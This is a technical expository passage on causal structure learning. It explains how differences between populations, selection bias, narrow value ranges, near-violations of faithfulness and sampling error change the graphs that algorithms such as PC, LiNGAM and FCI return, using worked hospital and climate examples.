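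Comparing hospitals also helps in the three-variable case. The collider graph from B doesn't fit the data from A, where exercise and mood are correlated. The triangle from A fits both, but a triangle fits any distribution over three variables, so this doesn't show that it is correct. Still, because the two graphs differ, either the hospitals had different true graphs or PC's assumptions had failed at one of them.

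The kind of cancellation determines what must differ between the hospitals for an exception to appear at only one of them. Exercise and mood are independent only if ab + c = 0, an equation that contains no variances. If the hospitals had the same coefficients, the cancellation would therefore occur at both or at neither, however much their patients' exercise habits differed. The equation for sleep and mood does contain variances, including that of X, which is why a different spread of ages was enough to change the pattern in the heart-drug example.

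### When arrow directions carry over too

A learner that uses more than the independence pattern may be able to carry over the whole DAG. LiNGAM, for example, checks which regression leaves an independent residual. For two variables, *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) shows that this check fails only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian.

Ni explains this with the Darmois-Skitovich theorem. Regressing the cause on the effect leaves a residual that, like the effect, mixes the cause and the noise. Two such mixtures can be independent only if both the cause and the noise are Gaussian.

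Suppose that the starting variable and the noise in the exercise, sleep and mood chains at hospitals A, B and C were uniform instead of Gaussian. With enough data, LiNGAM would return X → Z → Y at A and B, and Y → Z → X at C. If everything at B were Gaussian while A stayed uniform, LiNGAM could determine the DAG at A, but B's data would support only the class X – Z – Y. The DAG from A would still be true at B, but researchers couldn't confirm it there without further assumptions. Ni notes that if only some of the sources are Gaussian, the data may determine only some of the arrows in the class.

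Non-Gaussian noise also helps when effects cancel, because LiNGAM doesn't rely on faithfulness. In the physiotherapy example, PC's graph makes mood a cause of sleep. This requires the noise term for sleep to be half the difference between the true noise in sleep and the true noise in mood, while mood is the sum of the two. If the true noise terms are Gaussian with equal variances, their sum and difference are independent, so the wrong graph fits the data. If they are uniform instead, the sum and difference are uncorrelated but dependent, so LiNGAM would reject PC's graph and recover all three arrows, including the direct one from exercise to mood.

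Gaussian data can also determine a DAG if the mechanisms are linear and the analyst assumes that all the noise terms have the same variance. Ni explains that a variable with no parents then has the smallest variance, because every other variable adds its parents' contribution to its own noise. In the original chain at hospital A, where the assumption holds and the variances are 1, 2 and 3, this rule correctly puts exercise first. The rule also puts exercise first at hospital C, which has the same Gaussian distribution, but this is wrong because the assumption fails there. The assumption also depends on units, since recording sleep in minutes instead of hours multiplies its noise variance by 3,600 without changing the causal graph.

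## Which differences between populations change the graph that the data show?

Suppose that two hospitals start out with the same causal graph, exercise → sleep → mood. The joint distribution at each is then a product of three factors:

p(exercise) · p(sleep | exercise) · p(mood | sleep)

The hospitals may differ in what a factor looks like, or in which variables it depends on. Something that neither hospital records may affect the patients at only one of them. The hospitals may also differ in which patients enter the data, or in the range of values that those patients show. For a learner such as PC, which uses only the independence pattern, the consequences are as follows:

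| Difference between the populations | Effect on the independence pattern |
|---|---|
| A variable without causes has a new distribution | None, apart from rare cancellations |
| A mechanism has new parameters but the same inputs | None, apart from rare cancellations |
| A mechanism loses or gains an input | The pattern changes, because the true graph does |
| An unmeasured common cause is present in one population | Depends on which variables it affects |
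| Selection into the sample | New dependences if the selection acts on a collider or its descendant |
| A narrower range of values | A dependence can disappear although no mechanism has changed |

### A new distribution for a variable without causes

If hospital B's patients vary more in how much they exercise than hospital A's, only p(exercise) changes. The factor for mood still does not include exercise, so PC returns exercise – sleep – mood at both hospitals. The results can differ if effects cancel only at certain variances, as in the heart-drug example, or if everyone at one hospital exercises the same amount.

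In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give a reason to expect differences of this kind. They assume that a mechanism contains no information about the distribution of its input, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. For example, the cellular machinery that splices RNA may work the same way in different species, even though the genetic sequences it acts on differ.

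The assumption applies only in the causal direction. Suppose sleep equals exercise plus independent noise of variance 1 at both hospitals, and exercise has a variance of 1 at A and 4 at B. On average, one more unit of exercise goes with one more unit of sleep at both hospitals, but one more unit of sleep goes with 0.5 more units of exercise at A and 0.8 at B, because p(exercise | sleep) depends on how much exercise varies. PC still returns the same graph for both hospitals, since the two variables are dependent at each.

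### New parameters for a mechanism

A mechanism's function can change, for instance if sleep has twice the effect on mood at B, or its noise can change, for instance if moods vary more among B's patients for reasons unrelated to sleep. In either case the distribution factorises over the same graph, so by Meek's theorem the independence pattern almost always stays the same.

This also means that running PC separately at each hospital cannot detect the change, but comparing the hospitals' conditional distributions can. If only the mechanism for mood differs, p(sleep | exercise) is the same at both hospitals but p(mood | sleep) is not. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (Dai, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes how methods for experimental data use such comparisons to orient edges, which is one of the benefits of learning from several datasets together.

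### A mechanism that loses or gains an input

An intervention that replaces a mechanism deletes the arrows into the variable it targets and leaves the others in place. In the chain exercise → sleep → mood, the result depends on the target:

- If hospital B assigns exercise at random, no arrow disappears, because exercise had no causes in the graph. The pattern is the same as at A.
- If B gives its patients random doses of a sleeping drug so strong that exercise no longer matters, the arrow from exercise to sleep disappears. Exercise is then independent of both sleep and mood.
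- If B gives a drug that sets mood regardless of sleep, the arrow from sleep to mood disappears, and mood is independent of both other variables.

Under faithfulness, removing one arrow and changing nothing else always alters the pattern, because some conditioning set separates two variables exactly when no edge joins them.

The change can also reveal arrow directions. In the triangle of age, blood pressure and heart disease, PC cannot orient any edge. But if doctors at B adjust medication until blood pressure is independent of age, PC returns age → heart disease ← blood pressure there. If the doctors changed only how blood pressure is determined, those two arrows are also correct at A, where the data alone could not have shown their directions.

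Mechanisms can gain or lose inputs without a planned experiment. Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, mention a closed window, which stops the outdoor temperature from affecting a room, and damaged insulation, which lets an electrical current flow where there was none. Policies can also change the graph. For example, a law that guarantees sick pay removes the arrow from health to income. If one law removes an arrow and another adds its reverse, the pattern may stay the same even though the graph has changed, as it did for the two countries where the arrow between income and health points in opposite directions.

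### An unmeasured common cause in one population

Suppose some of hospital B's patients work night shifts, which the hospital doesn't record, and none of A's patients do. Whether the pattern changes depends on what shift work affects. In the three cases below, shift work has a variance of 1 at B, and a one-unit increase in it lowers each variable it affects by one unit. Every other coefficient and noise variance is 1.

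If shift work reduces exercise and worsens mood, exercise and mood have a partial correlation of 0.32 given sleep. PC therefore keeps the edge between them and returns a triangle of exercise, sleep and mood at B, although exercise affects mood only through sleep.

If shift work reduces exercise and sleep but has no direct effect on mood, the pattern stays the same. Among patients who sleep equally well, neither exercise nor shift work predicts mood, so PC returns exercise – sleep – mood at both hospitals. Estimates based on this graph may still not carry over. At B, one more unit of exercise is associated with 1.5 more units of sleep, but the true effect is 1.

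If shift work reduces sleep and worsens mood, PC again adds an edge between exercise and mood, even though shift work does not affect exercise. Sleep is now a collider between exercise and shift work. Among patients who sleep equally well, those who exercise more are more likely to work nights, since something must have offset the benefit of exercise to their sleep. They therefore tend to be in a worse mood. The partial correlation of exercise and mood is −0.32, so exercise seems to harm mood directly.

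In the two cases that produce a triangle, FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, would still return three edges at B and two at A, so the graphs would not match. It would leave open whether the edges at B are arrows or result from an unmeasured variable.

### Selection into the sample

Suppose two fair coins, X and Y, are tossed, and Z records whether at least one lands heads. Over all tosses, the coins are independent. Among tosses with Z = 1, three outcomes are equally likely: both heads, only X heads, and only Y heads. X is heads in two of the three, so its probability of heads is 2/3. If Y is heads, X is heads in one of the two remaining outcomes, so the probability falls to 1/2. If Y is tails, X must be heads.

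In the kept tosses, the two coins are therefore dependent, and PC would join X and Y by an edge. The true graph is X → Z ← Y, with Z as a collider. Selecting on a variable adds dependence when that variable is a collider or a descendant of one. Suppose a friend's report, a descendant of Z, is correct 90% of the time, and we keep the tosses for which the friend reports a head. X is then heads with probability 0.64 overall, 0.5 if Y is heads and 0.9 if Y is tails, so the coins are still dependent, but less strongly than when we select on Z itself.

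If the friend instead reports only on X, and we keep the tosses where the friend reports heads, X is biased towards heads but Y remains fair and independent of X. Likewise, if age has no causes in the graph, a hospital that favours older patients changes the distribution of age but not the graph.

Selection works like conditioning on an extra variable S that has the same value for everybody in the sample. Entering a sample usually affects none of the recorded variables, so S has no arrows out of it and can open paths but can't block any. According to Dai and colleagues, selection creates a false edge between two variables with no arrow between them, making them dependent whatever one conditions on, exactly when both directly affect selection or they share an effect that leads to selection.

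Two clinics draw their patients from a population with the graph exercise → sleep → mood. One admits only people in a low mood. Only mood directly affects admission there, so exercise and mood remain independent given sleep, and PC's graph is correct. The other runs a programme for people who exercise little and are in a low mood. PC's graph from its data has a false edge between exercise and mood.

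Selection can be less obvious than a clinic's admission rule. The UCLA causality blog's *Flowers of the First Law of Causal Inference (3)* (2015) notes that people may volunteer for trials because of financial or medical incentives. If poverty and illness each make people more likely to volunteer, income and health will be associated among the volunteers even in a country where neither affects the other.

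Researchers can also introduce selection when they divide their data into populations. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (Günther, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from climate science. Rain and latent heat flux, the heat that evaporating water carries away, both affect soil moisture. Running a learner only on the records with dry soil creates a false association between rain and heat flux, because soil moisture is their common effect.

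Schölkopf and colleagues, citing earlier work by Storkey, point out that selecting a sample on a variable influenced by both a cause and its effect changes the distribution of the cause and the distribution of the effect given the cause. A comparison of two samples could then suggest that a mechanism differs between hospitals when only the admission rules differ.

### Interventions on a selected sample

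Researchers usually select participants before treating them, and Dai and colleagues show that this order matters. In one of their examples, blood glucose and hearing both contribute to Alzheimer's disease, but neither affects the other. A trial enrols only people with the disease, so glucose and hearing are dependent among its participants. The trial then gives some participants a drug that lowers glucose.

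Hearing has the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups, but the relation between glucose and hearing differs. The same pattern would appear if hearing affected glucose, so standard methods that combine experimental and observational data would draw a false arrow from hearing to glucose. A trial on glucose alone cannot distinguish this arrow from selection, but adding a trial that changes hearing can.

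An intervention can even remove an independence that remained after selection. In another of their examples, shrubs attract birds and birds eat pests, so the graph is shrubs → birds → pests. An ecologist studies only fields with many pests. In these fields, shrubs and pests are independent given birds, as the graph implies. After the ecologist plants shrubs, fields with more shrubs have fewer pests than other fields with the same number of birds.

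Suppose the ecologist gives each field a new number of shrubs, and two fields end up with equally many birds although one has many shrubs and the other has few. The field with few shrubs must attract birds for some other reason, such as a nearby pond. It probably had many birds before the planting too, so it would have had enough pests to enter the study only if something else, such as the crop, favoured them. The crop is still there, so this field still has more pests than the other. Without selection, interventions never add dependences in this way.

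### Learners that use more than independences

Selection that leaves the independence pattern intact can still mislead a learner like LiNGAM, which chooses the causal direction whose regression residual is independent of the predictor. In the earlier example, Y = X + ε, with X and ε uniform between −1 and 1. If we keep only the cases where Y is greater than 1, X and ε both lie between 0 and 1. When X is close to 0, ε must be close to 1, but when X is close to 1, ε can be almost anything in that range. Regressing Y on X therefore leaves a residual whose spread grows with X, and regressing X on Y leaves one whose spread shrinks as Y grows. Neither residual is independent of its predictor, so LiNGAM has no sound basis for choosing a direction.

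In *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias*, Qiu, Montagna and colleagues (2026) study hard selection, where a fixed rule decides whether each case enters the sample. They found that this selection does not change the score, which is the gradient of the log-density, inside the region that the rule accepts. In that region, the sample's density is the population's density divided by the proportion of cases accepted. The logarithms of the two densities therefore differ by a constant, which disappears when one takes derivatives.

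Suppose X and Y are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their log-density is −x²/2 − y²/2 plus a constant. If a study keeps only the cases with X + Y > 0, X and Y have a correlation of about −0.47 in the sample, and the PC algorithm would draw an edge between them. But the mixed derivative of the log-density with respect to x and y is 0 at every point in the sample, as in the population. In the models that Qiu and colleagues consider, where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, this derivative is zero exactly when the two variables are independent in the full population given all the others.

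Their learner, CHess, also uses derivatives to find the direction of arrows. A variable's score involves its own noise and the noise of its effects in the graph, so the score of a variable with no effects involves only its own noise. CHess estimates how many noise sources contribute to each variable's score, removes the variable with the fewest, and repeats. In theory this works under hard selection unless the mechanisms are linear and the noise is Gaussian.

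Qiu and colleagues simulated data with five variables and skewed noise, and gave each algorithm 1,000 cases, either from the whole population or from the tenth with the highest values on a random weighted sum of all the variables. They scored the arrows by F1, which is 1 for a perfect graph. Sampling only from that tenth lowered the score of DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM, from 0.99 to 0.64, and that of CHess from 0.90 to 0.76. With ten variables, DirectLiNGAM's score fell from 0.98 to 0.56 and CHess's from 0.72 to 0.59.

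Without selection, CHess was therefore less accurate than DirectLiNGAM, and with selection it was only slightly more accurate on the larger graphs. Qiu and colleagues report that the score is hard to estimate when selection is severe. Their theory also excludes soft selection, where the chance of entering the sample varies gradually, as it probably does when people volunteer.

Other algorithms give a less specific answer. FCI allows for both selection and hidden common causes, and marks the parts of the graph that the data don't determine. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) presents an algorithm that also allows for both but learns only the direct causes and effects of one target variable. In theory, it finds as many of them as a search over the whole graph would. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) also addresses selection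 and hidden common causes together.

### A narrower range of values

Suppose that a plant doesn't grow below freezing, that above freezing it grows faster on warmer days, and that winter days are always below freezing. The graph is season → temperature → growth. Growth varies with temperature in the summer data but not in the winter data. Suppose a second plant is dormant all winter, whatever the temperature. Its winter data look the same as the first plant's, but on an unusually warm winter day, the first plant would grow and the second would not.

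Günther and colleagues defined several graphs to separate these cases, and Rabel and colleagues studied when data can distinguish them. Each graph has an arrow from X to Y if the mechanism for Y gives different results for different values of X. The graphs differ in which mechanism they use and over which values:

| Graph | Mechanism | Values considered | First plant: temperature → growth | Dormant plant: temperature → growth |
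|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union graph | That of the whole year | Those that occur in any season | Yes | Yes |
| Physical graph for winter | That of winter | Those that occur in any season | Yes | No |
| Descriptive graph for winter | That of winter | Those that occur in winter | No | No |

The physical graph contains every arrow in the descriptive graph, and the union graph contains every arrow in the physical graph. The definitions refer to mechanisms rather than independences, so none of these graphs contains false edges from selection. In the soil example, the descriptive graph for dry soil has no edge between rain and heat flux, although the two are associated in the records with dry soil.

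The descriptive graph is the simplest account of winter alone, since fitting a curve for growth against temperature to winter data would be useless. The physical graph is the one to use for transferring knowledge, because it represents mechanisms as stable and omits an arrow only if the mechanism behind it is gone. If no season ever had days above freezing, even the union graph would lack the arrow from temperature to growth for both plants, and no data from those seasons could reveal it.

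### Telling the physical and descriptive graphs apart

Winter data alone cannot show whether an arrow has disappeared because the mechanism changed or because the relevant values are missing, but Rabel and colleagues show that the rest of the graph sometimes can. A mechanism that differs between seasons must have season as one of its inputs. So if season isn't a direct cause of growth in the union graph, the mechanism for growth is the same all year, and any arrow into growth that is missing in winter must be missing because of the range of winter temperatures.

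Applying this rule requires some knowledge of arrow directions. In the graph season – temperature – growth, the data may not rule out that growth affects temperature, in which case the season could have changed the mechanism for temperature. Suppose researchers also record hours of daylight, which lie between season and temperature. The summer data then give the graph season – daylight – temperature – growth, and the winter data give the same graph without the last edge. Neither temperature nor growth is adjacent to season, so season can't have changed the mechanism of either directly. The physical graph for winter therefore keeps the edge between temperature and growth, and the difference between the two graphs comes from the winter temperatures.

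A missing arrow can instead be attributed to a changed mechanism if the range of inputs can't have changed. Suppose the arrow from age to blood pressure is missing at hospital B, and the hospital is a direct cause of blood pressure in the union graph. Suppose also that the hospital doesn't influence age or share any causes with it. Ages then have the same distribution at both hospitals, so the missing arrow must reflect a different mechanism, such as B's use of medication. Rabel and colleagues say that such direct evidence is rare.

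Many cases lie in between, because the population affects both the mechanism and the range of its inputs. For these, Rabel and colleagues sketch a statistical test. Researchers learn the mechanism from all the data and assume that it also holds in the population where the arrow is missing. They calculate whether the independence test would probably have detected the dependence in that population, given the input values that occur there. If so, the missing arrow is evidence that the mechanism has changed.

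One example is a solar-powered weather station. Normally, the angle of its panels affects how much power it gets. If this dependence disappears in daylight, when it should be easy to detect, the mechanism that turns the panels has probably broken. If it disappears at night, there is no reason to suspect the mechanism, because no angle produces power in the dark. The physical graph therefore keeps the arrow from angle to power.

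Independence tests can't always recover even the descriptive graph. If two variables both affect which population a case belongs to, selection can make them dependent in a population where one no longer influences the other. Rabel and colleagues construct an example in which no independence test can show that the arrow is missing. Their results also assume no hidden common causes and a recorded variable that labels the populations, and they don't cover errors from finite samples.

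In a finite sample, a narrow range of values can hide an edge, just as a range that excludes the relevant values can. Suppose that Y = X + noise, where the noise has variance 1 but X has a variance of only 0.01 at one hospital. The correlation there is about 0.1. With 500 patients and a significance level of 0.01, the PC algorithm's threshold is about 0.115, so it would miss the edge more often than not.

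### Does independence hold regardless of support?

Berrevoets and colleagues assume that independences don't depend on a population's support, the range of values that occur in it. This assumption is safe for independences that the graph implies, unless a population's range is narrower because of selection on a collider. For example, if exercise has no direct effect on mood, exercise and mood are independent given sleep among both good and bad sleepers.

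The assumption fails for independences that appear only because the data cover a narrow range, such as the independence of growth and temperature in winter. The risk is therefore in going from a narrow range to a wide one. An independence found among days from −20°C to 30°C should also hold among days below freezing, but one found in data from only those colder days may not hold in July.

Whether a narrow range of values can hide an arrow depends on the mechanism. A linear effect is never flat, so with enough data it can be detected even in a narrow range. An effect with a threshold or ceiling may be missed. A drug may do nothing below a certain dose, and data from a hospital that prescribes only low doses would then show dose and outcome as independent, though they are dependent elsewhere. Berrevoets and colleagues call their assumption mild, which seems fair for linear systems but too generous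 for much of medicine and climate science. They avoid the problem when they split a single dataset for D-Struct, because each subset can draw on the full range of values.

### When nobody has recorded the populations

All of this assumes that each case is labelled with its population. In climate records, a mechanism may change at unknown times or places. Rabel and Runge give the example of a grid of 100 by 100 locations where one causal link exists only in the southern half and another only in the eastern half. Each quadrant therefore has a different graph, but the data don't include the boundaries between them.

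Rabel and Runge see two problems with dividing the data into populations first and then running a learner on each. If ten links can each be present or absent, there may be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different graphs, with few cases for each. The division will also contain mistakes, and with more data the independence tests become sensitive enough to detect them. In their simulations, methods of this kind became substantially worse on large datasets.

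They instead change the independence test so that it has three possible results for each pair of variables and each conditioning set: independent, dependent, or independent in some parts of the data and dependent in others. Existing learners such as PC and FCI can use these results with little modification. The output is one graph that marks the links present in only some parts of the data, and the method does not require knowing which parts those are.

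The method relies on assumptions about how conditions change, for example that conditions persist over neighbouring times or places. Rabel and Runge show that no test can detect every departure from a single uniform population. If a causal link switched on and off at random from one location to the next, the data would look like a sample from one population with a weaker or noisier effect.

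## Why can two samples from one population give different graphs?

NOTEARS usually returned different graphs for two halves of one simulated dataset. PC can also return different graphs because it relies on independence tests of the sample, not on the population's true independence pattern, and test results vary by chance from one sample to the next.

### A weak edge

Suppose that an arrow joins two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.1, and that PC tests them for independence at the 5% level. In the version that Kalisch and Bühlmann analyse, PC converts the sample correlation r into Fisher's z:

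z = ½ · log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

PC deletes the edge if √(n − k − 3) · |z| is at most 1.96, where n is the number of patients, k is the number of conditioning variables, and z is the Fisher-transformed sample partial correlation. Across samples, z varies around 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − k − 3). With 1,000 patients and no conditioning variables, PC keeps the edge if the sample correlation exceeds about 0.062 in absolute value, which happens in 89% of samples. With 200 patients, the threshold is 0.139, and PC keeps the edge in only 29% of samples.

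If one sample has 1,000 patients and the other has 200, the probability that exactly one of them shows the edge is 0.89 × 0.71 + 0.11 × 0.29, or about 66%. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Patients in each sample | Chance that the samples disagree about the edge |
|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 20% |
| 200 and 200 | 41% |
| 1,000 and 200 | 66% |
| 10,000 and 200 | 71% |

Adding patients to only one sample can therefore make agreement less likely. Two samples are also unlikely to give exactly the same graph when it has many weak edges. With ten such edges and independent tests, two samples of 1,000 would agree on all ten about 11% of the time.

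### How one wrong test spreads

Suppose the true graph is exercise → sleep → mood, and sleep has a correlation of 0.3 with each of the other two variables. Exercise and mood then have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With 500 patients, PC almost always finds both true edges, but in about 48% of samples it fails to detect the correlation between exercise and mood. It then correctly deletes the edge between them, but because it did so without conditioning on sleep, it infers that sleep is a collider and returns exercise → sleep ← mood. In most of the other samples it returns the correct equivalence class, exercise – sleep – mood. PC would therefore return different arrowheads for two samples of 500 about half the time.

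A longer chain can produce a contradiction. Suppose that mood also affects work performance, again with a correlation of 0.3. If PC fails to detect any of the correlations between variables that aren't neighbours in the chain, it treats both sleep and mood as colliders, so the edge between them would have to point both ways. Colombo and Maathuis describe this kind of conflict. In the software they used, the later arrow overwrote the earlier one, so the result depended on the order of the variables.

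A wrong deletion can also leave a false edge elsewhere, because PC conditions only on sets of variables that all still share an edge with the same member of the pair being tested. In another of Colombo and Maathuis's examples, the true graph joins every pair of five variables except 1–2 and 2–4. Variables 2 and 4 are independent given 1 and 3 together. PC correctly deletes 1–2, then wrongly deletes 3–4 after a mistaken test. Variable 2 is no longer a neighbour of 1, and 4 is no longer a neighbour of 3, so PC never tests 2 and 4 given both 1 and 3, and it keeps the false edge 2–4. If PC had run that test before deleting 3–4, it would have removed the false edge.

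Two hospitals could thus get different graphs from identical data just by listing the variables in a different order. In Colombo and Maathuis's yeast gene data, about 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 edges that PC found appeared in no more than half of 25 random orderings. Their modified algorithm, PC-stable, makes the set of edges independent of the ordering by updating each variable's list of neighbours only after finishing all the tests with a given number of conditioning variables. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) notes that most recent versions of PC and FCI do something similar. PC-stable doesn't correct the wrong test result, though. In the five-variable example, it removes the false edge 2–4 under either ordering but still loses the true edge 3–4.

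### Near-violations of faithfulness

Strong effects can also produce a weak correlation when they nearly cancel. In the physiotherapy example, exercise improved mood through sleep by exactly as much as it worsened mood directly. Suppose instead that the direct effect is −0.9, making the total effect 0.1. This distribution is faithful, but the correlation between exercise and mood is only about 0.07. With 1,000 patients, PC fails to detect this correlation in about 39% of samples and returns the same wrong graph as when the effects cancel exactly. In most of the remaining samples, it returns the correct triangle.

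In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012, originally from 2003), Zhang and Spirtes proposed a stronger assumption that excludes such cases. A Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if every partial correlation that the graph doesn't force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. With λ = 0, this is ordinary faithfulness.

The assumption excludes much more than ordinary faithfulness does. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti, Bühlmann and Yu (2013) drew random linear models with coefficients uniform between −1 and 1 and noise variances of 1. They used 10,000 random graphs for each setting. Among sparse graphs of ten variables, with an average of two neighbours each, the share of models that broke the assumption was:

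| λ | Share with at least one near-violation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | About 90% |
| 0.001 | About 70% |

Finding a correlation of 0.01 in 80% of samples, at the 5% level, takes about 78,500 patients.

The share increases with the number of variables and with the density of the graph. For a tree of p variables with all arrows pointing away from the root, Uhler and colleagues prove that it is at least

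1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1)

The formula holds because each of the p − 1 coefficients has a probability λ of lying within λ of zero. With λ = 0.01, the bound is 9% for ten variables and 63% for a hundred. The bound is higher for graphs with several routes between variables, because the effects along those routes can nearly cancel. With ten variables, it is 37% if the edges form a single loop, and above 99.9% if one variable affects a tenth through eight separate intermediates.

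Uhler and colleagues also excluded weak arrows by requiring every coefficient to be at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This greatly reduced the share for trees but barely changed it for the graph with eight intermediates.

A model counts toward these figures if it has a single near-violation, even if PC would get most of its edges right, so they don't mean that PC gets 90% of real graphs badly wrong. Some of the near-violations involve tests that PC doesn't need, but restricting the count to the edges and conditioning sets that PC might use reduced the share only slightly. The uniform distribution of coefficients is a bigger limitation, since nobody knows how real mechanisms are distributed. More coefficients near zero would make near-violations more common, and more coefficients near −1 or 1 would make them rarer.

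Recent simulations show that density also matters beyond linear Gaussian models. Kugler and colleagues cite a finding by Olko and colleagues (2025) that strong faithfulness is also less common in denser graphs when mechanisms are nonlinear. In their own simulations of 50 variables and 1,000 cases, the score-based learner FLOP became much less accurate as graphs became denser, while DirectLiNGAM, which doesn't assume faithfulness, remained comparatively stable. They suggest near-violations of faithfulness as an intuitive explanation for FLOP's errors.

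### No sample size is always enough

Under ordinary faithfulness, PC is pointwise consistent, meaning that for any faithful distribution, its chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows, provided the significance level falls at a suitable rate. But the sample size needed depends on the distribution, which is unknown. Uniform consistency is the stronger property that the worst error rate over all allowed distributions goes to zero. It would let researchers choose in advance a sample size that keeps the risk of error below, say, 5%.

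*Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) proved that no method for inferring causal effects can be uniformly consistent under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions alone, if there may be unmeasured common causes. For every sample size, there are two distributions that the data can't distinguish but that have different causal effects. The proof covers score-based and Bayesian methods as well as independence tests. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) notes that uniform consistency is also impossible for learning features of the graph when there are no unmeasured common causes.

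In the physiotherapy example, faithfulness rules out only a direct effect of exactly −1. If the effect is −0.999, PC still misses the correlation between exercise and mood in about 89% of samples of a million patients. However large the sample, a direct effect close enough to −1 creates the same problem.

Pointwise consistency is therefore weak evidence that a learner will produce repeatable results. Kugler and colleagues point out that any algorithm becomes pointwise consistent if it also runs GES and returns whichever graph scores better.

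Zhang and Spirtes prove that strong faithfulness restores uniform consistency for learning the equivalence class, for any fixed λ, however small. Researchers then have to assume that no near-violation exists, which is hard to take for granted given Uhler and colleagues' results. Zhang and Spirtes also consider a weaker assumption, that a small partial correlation implies a small direct effect. This allows weak arrows, but a uniformly consistent algorithm must then sometimes return "no conclusion". When comparing two hospitals, that may be a better answer than a missing edge, because it doesn't contradict an edge found at the other hospital.

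### Problems with the tests themselves

The calculations so far assume Gaussian data, for which a partial correlation test is the right one. For other continuous data, no test works for every distribution. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if a test wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution, it also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, so it does no better than rejecting at random.

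Conditional independence is hard to test when the conditioning variable is continuous, because that variable can hide information. Suppose the fifteenth and later decimal places of a patient's hours of sleep encoded exactly how much the patient exercised. Anyone who knew the full sleep value would also know the exercise value, so exercise and mood would be independent given sleep. But a finite sample wouldn't reveal the code, and the data could look just like data from a population in which exercise and mood are dependent given sleep. A test that must almost never reject independence in the first population therefore can't often reject it in the second.

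The difficulty of testing conditional independence disappears if the conditioning variable has only a few values, because researchers can test for independence within each group. Otherwise they need to make assumptions about the distribution. Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts each of the two variables from the conditioning variable and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is reliable if the predictions are accurate enough.

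*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden information doesn't seem to explain why popular tests often fail. The paper studies a widely used test based on kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two data points are, and attributes its false positives largely to errors in estimating how the variables depend on the conditioning variable. Detecting real dependence requires choosing a suitable kernel for the conditioning variable, but this choice also tends to increase false positives.

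Such false positives can make samples of different sizes give different graphs. In one of Shah and Peters's examples, X and Y are independent given Z, but both vary more when Z is far from zero. A test for any dependence between the errors in predicting X and Y from Z will often detect this shared pattern in a large sample and wrongly keep the edge between X and Y. In a small sample, the test may miss the pattern and correctly remove the edge.

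Researchers can calculate the chance of finding one edge, as in the example with a correlation of 0.1, but they lack tools for estimating expected power for a whole graph, according to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026). They can resample their data instead.

### Bootstrap edge frequencies

The bootstrap creates a new dataset by drawing n patients at random from the original n, with replacement, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. Researchers run the learner on several hundred of these datasets and count how often each edge appears in the resulting graphs. An edge that appears in 98% of them doesn't depend on a few unusual patients, while one that appears in 50% could easily have been absent from the original graph.

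An edge's frequency across bootstrap datasets isn't the probability that the edge is real. Bootstrap datasets are drawn from the original sample, so they tend to repeat its chance correlations. If two Gaussian variables are independent, a test at the 5% level finds a correlation in 5% of fresh samples, but in about 17% of bootstrap datasets on average. The frequency of a real but weak edge is also hard to interpret. For a true correlation of 0.1 and 200 patients, it would lie between about 5% and 77% for the middle 80% of possible samples.

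The bootstrap also cannot detect an error that every sample shares. In the night-shift example, an unrecorded common cause gave exercise and mood a partial correlation of 0.32 given sleep. With 1,000 patients, the learner would draw a false edge between them from nearly every bootstrap dataset. An arrow's direction can be misleadingly stable if the learner breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as the order of the variables.

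### A baseline for comparing populations

Suppose hospital A has 1,000 patients, hospital B has 200, and the SHD between their learned graphs is 12. To tell whether 12 is large, researchers need to know how far apart the graphs would be if both samples came from one population. They can estimate this by pooling the patients, dividing them at random into groups of 1,000 and 200, learning a graph from each group and recording the SHD. If they repeat this many times and often get 12 or more, the original SHD of 12 is no evidence that the hospitals differ. If only 1% of the random divisions give 12 or more, the two hospitals' distributions probably differ.

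The groups must have the same sizes as the original samples. With ten edges as weak as the one in the first example, graphs learned from samples of 1,000 and 200 from one population would differ on 6.6 edges on average, while graphs from two samples of 1,000 would differ on 2.0. A researcher who used 2.0 as the baseline for hospitals A and B would mistake the effect of sample size for a difference between the hospitals.

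The SHD can be well above the baseline even when the hospitals have the same causal graph, because the random division mixes their distributions. If B's patients vary less in how much they exercise, for instance, PC will miss more edges there than in a random group of the same size. The causal graphs can also differ when the SHD is within the baseline, since 200 patients may be too few to show that an arrow is missing. Bootstrapping each hospital separately can show which edges to investigate. An edge that appears in 95% of A's bootstrap datasets and 5% of B's is a good candidate, but frequencies of 60% and 40% could easily come from two samples of the same population.

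## Why do some learners change their answer when only the distribution changes?

With unlimited data, PC returns the same CPDAG at any two hospitals that share an independence pattern. Learners that search for a graph by gradient descent, and neural networks trained on simulated datasets, can return different graphs at the two hospitals because their output also depends on properties of the distribution that can change while the pattern stays the same, such as each variable's variance.

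### Turning the search into a smooth problem

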